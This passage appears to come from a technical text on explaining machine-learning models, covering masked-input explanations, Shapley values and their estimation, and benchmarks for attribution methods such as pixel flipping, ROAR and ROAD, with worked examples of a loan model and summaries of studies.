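As with the polar bear and the snow, the inpainter makes the conclusion less certain. It can use a guitar's phases to restore typical guitar magnitudes, so the classification might be attributed entirely to phase even if the network used only magnitudes. Replacing the magnitudes with those of a randomly chosen recording would help show whether the network uses the phases themselves or only the restored magnitudes.

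### Buildings or measurements?

In another experiment, Heiß and colleagues explained a network that predicts the strength of a radio signal throughout a city. The network receives the transmitter's location, a map with some buildings missing, and signal measurements from several places. In one example, it correctly predicted a radio shadow for a building that wasn't on its map. It could have inferred this from the measurements or from the pattern of the surrounding buildings.

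Each building and each measurement was one component, so there were few enough components for greedy search. The distortion was the squared change in the predicted signal within a small area around the missing building. Hiding a building meant erasing it from the map. Different fillings were tried for hidden measurements, and the choice of filling changed what the explanation meant.

One option is to set a hidden measurement to zero, which is how the network's input already represents places without measurements. Few kinds of input have a natural value for missing data. The other option is to have a second network predict the measurement from only the transmitter's location and the kept buildings. With few buildings on the map, little blocks the signal, so the predicted signal is too strong. The search then has to find the components that weaken it.

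When the researchers filled in all hidden measurements this way, the search picked weak signals in the shadow of the missing building, at places where the incomplete map showed a clear line of sight to the transmitter. When they filled in only 2.5% and deleted the rest, the search also picked strong signals just in front of the building, which keep the network from predicting too large a building. In both cases the measurements explained the shadow well, though the search also kept some buildings. The published evidence is a few example maps.

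Kolek and colleagues went on to use this finding in training. They added a term to the training loss that penalises any change in the prediction at the missing building's location when all the other buildings disappear from the map:

$$\big\lVert \Phi_J(x) - \Phi_J(\tilde x) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $J$ is the set of pixels that the missing building covers, and $\tilde x$ is the input without any buildings. The term applies only when the missing building is in the transmitter's line of sight, and it encourages the network to rely on measurements there. This makes hiding part of the training objective, with an empty map as the baseline.

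## Turning subsets into a score for each feature

A mask search returns a subset of components, or something close to one. Many widely used explanation methods use the same kind of obfuscated inputs but return one number per component. They keep various subsets, average the model's output over random fillings of the rest, and summarise the averages.

### Average output instead of distortion

Most of these methods use the value function

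$$v(S) = \mathbb E[\Phi(y)],$$

which is the model's mean output when we keep $S$ and randomise the rest. Unlike expected distortion, it ignores how much the output varies between fillings, so it can miss a component completely. Suppose a model simply returns its only input, which is 0.5, and the replacement values are 0 and 1 with equal probability. Then $v$ is 0.5 whether we keep the input or hide it, so any score based on changes in $v$ is zero, even though the model uses nothing else and hiding the input gives a distortion of 1/8.

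The advantage of $v$ is that it distinguishes components that raise the mean output from those that lower it, so a component's score can be positive or negative. Distortion treats a rise and a fall of the same size alike.

For the lender who approves applicants with a salary or savings and a clean credit record, $v(S)$ is the probability of approval. For $x = (1,1,1)$ and fair coins, $v(S)$ is 3/8 if we keep nothing, 1/2 if we keep the salary, the savings or both, 3/4 if we keep only the record, and 1 if we keep the record and at least one of the others. The methods below differ in how they turn these eight values into a score for each of the three features.

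### Hiding one component at a time

The simplest score is the drop in output when we hide a single component and keep all the others. Prediction difference analysis, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, does this with patches of an image. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of that work, lists the steps. For each patch, the algorithm draws several fillings, averages the class probability over them, and computes

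$$\log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x \text{ without the patch}),$$

where the odds are $p/(1-p)$. A pixel's score is the average over all the patches that cover it. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 3.5, slightly more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, which scores 3.2. With patches of 10 by 10 pixels, a 224 by 224 image has 46,225 patch positions. At ten fillings each, that means 462,250 runs of the classifier, which helps explain why one image took so long.

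For the lender, we can score each component by how much hiding it lowers the mean output. Hiding the record lowers the mean by 1/2. Hiding only the salary or only the savings changes nothing, because the applicant still has the other. Both therefore score zero, although hiding them together lowers the mean to 3/4, because a method that hides one component at a time can't detect evidence that another component can replace.

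### Averaging over random masks

Hiding many components at once solves this problem. *RISE* (2018) draws random masks, runs the classifier on each masked image, and scores a pixel by the mean output over the masks that keep it. RISE replaces hidden pixels with zeros, but we can compute the same mean for the lender while replacing hidden components with coin tosses. If each mask keeps each component with probability 1/2, the salary and the savings score 3/4 and the record scores 15/16.

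These scores are hard to interpret on their own. A fourth answer that the lender ignores would still score 45/64, or about 0.70, because that is the mean output over all masks. If we subtract from each component's score the mean output over the masks that hide it, the scores become 3/32, 3/32 and 15/32, and the ignored answer gets zero.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. In the linear version, that model is

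$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i,$$

and the coefficients $\beta_i$ are the scores. LIME samples masks, runs the classifier on the resulting inputs, and chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error. Masks closer to the original input get more weight, and a penalty keeps the model simple.

The weights can decide whether a component gets any credit. Without the penalty, and with equal weight on all eight masks, the lender's coefficients are 3/32, 3/32 and 15/32, the same as the differences we just computed from random masks. If only the masks that hide at most one component get weight, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1/2, the same as for hiding one component at a time. Narrowing the neighbourhood can therefore move LIME's coefficients from the first set to the second. The equal-weight fit also predicts an approval probability of 33/32 for the complete application, which is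 an error because it is above 1.

### Averaging over all orders

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the components are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its average output. We start with everything hidden, reveal the components one by one, and credit each with the change in $v$ when we reveal it. Since the credit depends on the order, we average over all orders:

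$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. For the lender there are six orders:

| Order | Salary | Savings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary, savings, record | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| salary, record, savings | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
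| savings, salary, record | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| savings, record, salary | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| record, salary, savings | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| record, savings, salary | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| **average** | **1/12** | **1/12** | **11/24** |

Each row adds up to 5/8, and so do the averages. This is the original output of 1 minus the average output of 3/8.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using these numbers. They consider all explanations made of a constant plus one number per component, and require three properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers add up to the model's output, a property the LIME fit above lacks. Missingness means that a component absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a component contributes at least as much as before to every subset, its score does not fall.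 They show that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

The theorem takes the value function as given. It therefore can't settle the choice between marginal and conditional replacement.

### Scores and sufficient subsets

The smallest subsets that guarantee approval are {salary, record} and {savings, record}, so the record is required, along with either the salary or the savings. The Shapley values show that the record matters most and that the other two matter equally, but they don't show that either of those two is enough when combined with the record.

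Two models can have the same Shapley values even when different subsets guarantee their outputs. For example, a points system could start at −1/4 and add 1/6 for a salary, 1/6 for savings and 11/12 for a clean record. With the same coin tosses, it has the same output for our applicant, the same average output and the same Shapley values as the lender. But each component affects the total independently, so the only subset that guarantees the original output is all three. If the applicant loses their salary, the points system's output falls by 1/6, while the lender still approves the loan.

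The subsets are incomplete too, because they don't show how much each feature contributes. We can't tell from {salary, record} that the record alone gets us to 3/4 and the salary alone only to 1/2. And if a search returns only one of the two subsets, the other component looks irrelevant.

The two kinds of answer can also conflict, as they do for the earlier applicant with savings and a clean record but no salary. The savings and the record guarantee approval, and no other pair does, so the missing salary is not part of any minimal guarantee. But its Shapley value is −1/12, because not having a salary lowers the chance of approval while the other answers are still unknown.

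*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats such cases as errors. It defines a relevant feature as one that belongs to at least one irreducible set of features that guarantees the prediction. It shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one.

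This kind of reversal can occur with only four binary features. Suppose a bank approves anyone without a warning on their file, and anyone who has three particular guarantors. An applicant has a warning and all three guarantors. The guarantors secure the loan with or without the warning, so the warning is irrelevant in this sense. But if each feature is resampled by an independent fair coin flip, the warning's Shapley value is −17/64, while each guarantor's is 15/64. Ranking the features by absolute value therefore puts the warning first.

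This ranking isn't obviously wrong, because the warning does reduce the bank's approval rate, from 100% to 1 in 8. The ranking is a poor answer to "what secured this loan?" but a reasonable one to "what makes this applicant's chances differ from the average?". With only a list of scores, readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

### KernelSHAP and its two sampling errors

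Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. But a Shapley value is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, averaging a component's contribution over 10,000 random orders gives a standard error of at most 0.01. There is no comparable shortcut for the smallest sufficient subset, because finding it requires a search.

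KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, estimates all the scores together. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but gives each subset the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the empty subset and the full one, which forces the fitted model to match $v$ exactly at both. If every subset is included, fitting with these weights gives coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For ten components, a subset that keeps one of them has 70 times the weight of a subset that keeps five. For the lender's three components, all subsets other than the empty and full ones have equal weight, and the fit gives 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24. The fitted model still only approximates $v$, predicting 11/12 for {salary, record} when the true value is 1.

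In practice, KernelSHAP has two sources of sampling error. It usually fits the regression to a random sample of subsets, and it estimates $v(S)$ for each one by filling the hidden components from a limited number of data rows, called the background.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error from sampling subsets. They couldn't prove that KernelSHAP's estimates are correct on average, so they derived a version that provably is. Its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ sampled subsets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many subsets. They explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times with each version. The original KernelSHAP had almost no bias and much lower variance than the new version, so they recommend the original. They also suggest pairing each sampled subset with its complement, so that a mask that keeps most components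 is balanced by one that hides them. This made both versions converge faster.

Sampling more subsets doesn't make up for a small background dataset. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors for a related score, which measures how features affect a model's loss over a whole population. One error is an average over the data rows and shrinks only with more rows, so it would remain even if we evaluated every subset. The other shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ sampled subsets.

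Reducing both errors is expensive because the costs multiply. With 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 102,400 runs of the model.

### When a new background changes the explanation

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations change from one run to the next. They kept the model and the input fixed, drew five different backgrounds of 100 rows, a size SHAP's tutorials often use, and compared every pair of runs.

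The results depended heavily on the dataset. The table shows how often two runs disagreed about the most important feature for a transformer designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Test inputs | Random background | Compressed background (CTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

CTE chooses rows that together represent the training data well. It helped on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, but the top feature still changed in about a third of comparisons.

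The scores themselves moved very little, so the explanations looked stable by the usual measure of distance between two lists of numbers. A linear model shows how such small changes can still reorder the features. Each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background average. With 100 rows, that average has a standard error of a tenth of the column's standard deviation, which is small but enough to swap two features whose scores are closer together than that.

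In the most striking example, the network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh, and no feature made the top three more than three times. The rankings were more consistent for most applicants. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

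Hwang and colleagues argue that the background is part of what a Shapley value measures, because a different background defines a different value function. This is clearest for K-means, which replaces the background with the centres of clusters in the data. K-means explanations changed little between runs, but they often differed from explanations based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those found with all the training data in 89% of comparisons using K-means and 6% using random rows.

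When the rows are drawn at random from the same training data, all runs estimate the same quantity, so a larger sample should bring them closer together. For the transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. The larger sample takes 16 times as many model evaluations.

The experiment didn't fully control the sampling of subsets, so some of the disagreement may come from that sampling rather than the background. On Give Me Some Credit, the background is probably the main cause, because the ten features have only 1,024 subsets and the budget covered them all. German Credit has 16 features, so its results contain errors from both subset sampling and the background.

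### Can anyone act on the scores?

Even exact Shapley values may not be enough to answer the questions people ask. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ there is 2. This output is the maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it, even though the large positive score might suggest that increasing $x$ would raise it.

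Components can also get equal scores when changing one would affect the output far more than changing another. Suppose a model multiplies independent components that each average zero. The mean output is then zero unless we keep every component, so each gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If there are two components, equal to 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 1/2. But adding 0.1 to the second would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by 1%.

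Kumar and colleagues trace this to the additivity axiom, one of the conditions that make Shapley values unique. It requires that a component's score for the sum of two value functions equal the sum of its scores for the two functions separately. The axiom suits models that are themselves sums, but there is little reason to expect it to produce useful numbers for other models.

Another problem is that the scores depend on what counts as a separate component. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent fair bits, $A$ and $B$, are both 1, and both are 1 in the input being explained. Each bit gets a score of 3/8. If we add a column $C$ that always equals $B$ and use conditional replacement, $A$ gets 5/12, and $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. Duplicating $B$ has lowered the total credit for its evidence from 3/8 to 1/3. Two audits of the same system could therefore report different scores for a sensitive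 attribute if only one includes a column that duplicates it.

Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why the output differs from the average, which may not be an outcome anyone could get. For example, the lender's average is 3/8, but every applicant gets either a yes or a no.

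*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of objection into a theorem that covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

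Suppose we use a feature's score to decide whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the model's output. The theorem applies to any rule that makes this decision from the score alone. The rule's lowest success rate among models whose output would rise, plus its lowest among models whose output would fall, can't exceed 100%, which is what a coin toss achieves.

The reason is clearest with a single feature. If a model that uses only income outputs 0.5 for an applicant and 0.3 on average, completeness fixes the score for income at 0.2. Whether the output rises or falls as income increases from the applicant's level, we can adjust the model's outputs for people with very different incomes to keep the average at 0.3, so the score stays the same. The theorem requires only that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood we care about and that the class of models, such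 as neural networks, is flexible enough to allow these adjustments.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To find the right answer for a feature, they ran the network with 20 values of that feature, each at most 10% of its range above or below the original. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting the direction of change and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

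These results matter because people do read the scores this way. In a study of clinical trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. But a feature can also score zero when it has a strong local effect that happens to leave the output at its average.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead that we decide what we want to know and then query the model directly. The check of 20 values takes 20 runs to answer the question about direction for one feature, so ten features take 200 runs. The SHAP estimates for tables used 500 subsets and 100 background rows, or up to 50,000 runs, and did worse. Direct queries need many more runs when features can act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would never wrongly flag a model that ignores the watermark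 and would detect over 90% of models that respond to it, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

Sufficient subsets don't solve this problem either. The theorem doesn't cover them, but they too depend on what the model does far from the original input, and they don't show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. For example, the sufficient subset for $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ is just $x$.

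### What the scores can still be used for

Sarpong and Commey respond to the critics with a checklist for reporting the choices behind a score, such as the value function and the background. This would help with the unstable rankings and the dispute over replacement distributions. It doesn't help someone decide whether to raise their income, because a Shapley value measures something else, even when fully documented.

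*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features. It proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas the functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof may need many linear pieces. It also proves a positive result for group scores. In the lender example, we could treat salary and savings as one group. Hiding both lowers the mean output from 1 to 3/4, so the group gets credit even from a method that hides one group at a time. Finding the right groups is difficult, so *Sum-of-Parts* trains a network to learn them along with its predictions.

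The scores also work well in some cases. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value and its distance from its average are enough to calculate exactly how changing that feature would affect the output. For other models, Kumar and colleagues allow that the scores may help guide an investigation, even if they don't settle it. For instance, a high score for a hospital's watermark on an X-ray is a good reason to edit the watermark and run the model again.

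## Testing explanations with the same operation

Editing a watermark and running the model again checks one explanation of one image. To compare explanation methods, researchers need a test that works on many images, and they rarely know which pixels a trained network used. Most tests therefore hide the components that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and measure how much the output changes. Many explanation methods use the same operation, so these tests may favour them.

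### Restoring the most relevant components first

Macdonald and colleagues score an attribution method with a relevance-ordering test:

1. Sort the components from most to least relevant, breaking ties at random.
2. Draw a completely random input from the replacement distribution.
3. Restore the original value of the most relevant component, then the next, and so on.
4. At each stage, average the distortion over many random draws.
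5. Plot the distortion against the number of restored components.

The test uses only the order of the features, so it can compare methods whose scores have different scales. For the lender and the applicant $(1,1,1)$, Shapley values rank the credit record first. The distortion is 5/16 before any feature is restored. Restoring the record, then the salary, then the savings brings it to 1/8, 0 and 0. A ranking that puts the record last gives 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

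When the ranking puts the record first, the curve matches the lender's rate-distortion function exactly, but in general a ranking gives only an upper bound on that function. For the earlier classifier with a matching pair and ten other bits, the best single component to keep is one of the ten, but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no ranking can be best at both sizes.

In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues ran this test on two networks. One classified MNIST digits with a test accuracy of 0.99, and the other classified colour photographs from the STL-10 dataset with an accuracy of 0.935. They used 50 images from each dataset, with 512 random fillings per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10. They compared their masks with SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the output score back through the layers),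 and three other methods.

On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for their masks. On STL-10 it also fell fastest for their masks while few components were restored, but their masks were not best at every rate. They expected this, because the method is designed to find a few highly relevant components. Ties probably contribute too, since all components with a mask value of 0 are ordered randomly. In the later work with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta report that combining several budgets, or optimising the ordering directly, worked better than the original method in this kind of test.

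### A test that suits one method

Macdonald and colleagues' 2019 comparison is circular. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training data, searched for masks with low distortion under that distribution, then scored every method by its distortion under the same distribution. The other methods had different aims and often filled in the unfixed part of the input differently.

The result is still informative because the search used density filtering, which only approximates the distortion, while the test used actual random draws. The low curves therefore show that the search found small sets of pixels that preserve the score under this distribution. They don't show that the same pixels would preserve it under another distribution, or that the other methods were wrong about the network.

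A test that uses the same filling as the method can also miss the method's mistakes. Suppose both replace hidden pixels with black. Hiding a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the method gives no credit to the black pupil of an eye, and the test can't detect the omission. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) makes the related point that the metrics used in such tests are often explanation methods themselves.

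### Hiding the most or the least relevant first

The relevance-ordering test is a variant of pixel flipping, which starts from the intact input. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes pixel flipping as replacing pixels with a placeholder value, from most to least relevant, and recording the model's output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting output curve indicates a better explanation. Researchers also run the test in the opposite order, where a larger area is better because hiding irrelevant pixels should change the output little.

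Hiding the least relevant components first gives the same partly hidden inputs as the relevance-ordering test, in reverse. It tests whether the top-ranked components are enough to preserve the output. Hiding the most relevant first tests whether losing them destroys it. For the lender, with coin tosses as the filling, the probability of approval changes as follows:

| Order of hiding | None hidden | One | Two | All | Average |
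|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| record, salary, savings | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.59 |
| savings, salary, record | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0.78 |
| random | 1 | 5/6 | 7/12 | 3/8 | 0.70 |

A fast drop shows that hiding these pixels with this filling changes the output, but not why. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients caused by far the fastest initial drop, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds random masks to the comparison and finds that both lost information and the strangeness of isolated pixels contribute to the drop.

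### How the filling changes the ranking

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) shows how easily the top-ranked method can change. The paper compares Integrated Gradients (IG), LRP and saliency, which uses the size of the plain gradient. The table lists the methods from best to worst.

| Filling | Most relevant hidden first | Least relevant hidden first |
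|---|---|---|
| pixels from a training image | IG, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, IG |
| diffusion model | LRP, saliency, IG | IG, LRP, saliency |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of these tests and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues then built 40 versions of the test from five fillings, four patch sizes and two networks, and ran them on 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they hid the most relevant patches first, and 23 when they hid the least relevant first. Someone proposing a new method could therefore choose a version of the test that favors it.

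Much of the disagreement comes from how sensitive the prediction is to hiding patches at random. If hiding a few random patches is enough to ruin the prediction, even a perfect ranking can't ruin it much faster, so hiding the most relevant patches first barely separates the methods. If the prediction changes little under most random hiding, hiding the least relevant patches first can't preserve it much better.

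Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the area for the most-relevant-first order from the area for the least-relevant-first order. For the lender, this gives 0.78 − 0.59, or about 0.19. A random ranking of features scores zero on average with any filling. The combined score reduced the number of different rankings of methods to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

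Agreement among the 40 versions doesn't prove that the ranking is correct, since all of them hide patches and could share an error. Blücher and colleagues also treat a filling as more reliable if the original class keeps a high score as random patches are hidden. Diffusion models did best on this measure, but the score would also stay high if they put the object back, as the inpainter did with the freight car. The comparison with a vision transformer is more reassuring, because filling patches with a diffusion model gave almost the same scores as leaving them out of the input.

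They also measured how much a method gains from using the same filling as the test. They computed Shapley values for 25 patches per image with four fillings, then tested each version with all four. On the combined score, the version with the matching filling scored highest in three of the four tests and was 0.0015 behind in the fourth. When the test used a simple inpainting algorithm, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatch scored 0.40. LRP scored 0.35, so the shared filling explains only part of Shapley values' lead over LRP. But even the mismatched Shapley values came from hiding the same 25 patches as the test, while LRP scored individual pixels, which the researchers averaged within patches.

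### Retraining on damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on them. In ROAR (remove and retrain), they use an explanation to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replace the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The explanation scores well if accuracy falls a lot.

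Accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs was 76.7%. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.5%. So most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets, with several levels of damage and five training runs each. Three gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two variants did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

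A good ROAR score shows that a new network can't easily recover the removed information from the remaining pixels, which depends mainly on the data. Suppose two bits always match the label, and the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation identifies the first bit, but a retrained model can use the second and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs cause this problem and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy of the information is removed.

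### When the mask gives away the answer

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object. If we remove the highlighted pixels, the retrained network can infer the object's side from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores badly.

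This is the same kind of code that L2X learned, and Rong and colleagues found it in ordinary explanations too. They trained a network to classify the small colour images in CIFAR-10 from the masks alone. For one explanation method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

They make the missing pixels hard to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, they find the values by solving a system of linear equations. They also add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern.

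This made the tests agree much more closely. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders of removal was −0.01, so a method's position in one test did not predict its position in the other. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 when removing the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 in the opposite order. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). It took 33 seconds per explanation method, compared with over an hour for ROAR.

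Because ROAD runs the original network, a good ROAD score is more direct evidence about that network than a good ROAR score. But both tests are sensitive to the shape of the region they remove. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels in bird photographs without using any explanation. A retrained network's accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed one random rectangle of the same area.

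A method can therefore improve its score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred existing explanations, which can't add any information about the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

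Song and colleagues also prove that a useless explanation can score higher on ROAR than an informative one. Suppose the label always equals the first of two independent bits. A procedure that ignores the model and always ranks the first bit higher gets a perfect score, even when the model being explained uses only the second.

### Tests with a known answer

When researchers plant the evidence themselves, they can check an explanation against a known answer instead of one inferred from the test. The backdoor benchmark, for example, uses planted triggers. A good score on it shows that the method can find that kind of signal in that kind of model.

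An answer planted in artificial data still has to match the question being tested. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contained any signal about the label. All 16 shared a strong source of noise. They ranked the 12 features without a signal as most important, which they call the worst possible ranking. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good score.

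But the original model probably did use those 12 features. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, and $x_2$ is the same noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly, although $x_2$ says nothing about it. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* shows that pixel flipping gives such features importance. In Hooker and colleagues' data, let the vector $a$ contain the strength of the signal in each feature and $d$ the strength of the shared noise. The weights of their least-squares model are then proportional to

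$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01}\, d.$$

For the 12 features without a signal, the entries of $a$ are zero but the weights generally aren't. The original model uses these features to cancel noise, so hiding them damages it. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the other four features. The planted ranking was therefore correct about which features contain the signal, but not about which ones the model used.

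*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic birds to avoid having to fill holes in photographs. Researchers can remove a whole part, such as a beak, and compare the network's outputs with and without it. A good explanation should reflect these differences. This is a cleaner test of what the network uses, at least for synthetic birds, but removing one part at a time can still miss parts that can replace each other, like salary and savings in the lender example.

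### Do people agree with the benchmarks?

None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) audits eight kinds of Shapley value that differ in their replacement distribution. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

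For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout stayed the same throughout.

The table compares these ratings with two benchmark scores. Deletion measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the top features are removed (lower is better), and insertion measures how quickly its confidence returns as they are restored (higher is better). In the clarity ratings, an odds ratio above 1 means people called the explanation clear more often than average. In the confidence ratings, it means they were more confident than without an explanation.

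| Replacement | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| column means | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| uniform noise | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| product of marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| counterfactual inputs | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
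| rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

Participants' ratings didn't match the benchmark scores. Zeros scored best on deletion, and rows with outputs in a chosen range scored best on insertion, but participants found both more confusing than average. They rated the product of marginals clearest, although it tied for the lowest insertion score. (The audit calls this variant "joint-marginal", although it draws each feature separately.) When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual cases, better benchmark scores didn't predict greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident with explanations that concentrated on fewer features.

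No variant measurably improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but column means, conditional replacement and counterfactual inputs raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to rely too much on the model. The audit measured confidence, not how often people followed a wrong prediction, so it supports this concern but doesn't confirm it.

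The estimates of accuracy are also imprecise. For the product of marginals, the reported standard error is compatible with odds of a correct decision from 19% lower to 74% higher. Participants' ratings do show that a high benchmark score is poor evidence that people will find an explanation clear. They don't show that the benchmarks fail to measure faithfulness to the model, because a clear explanation can be wrong about the model and participants had no way to check.

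## Resampling the tokens of a language model's prompt

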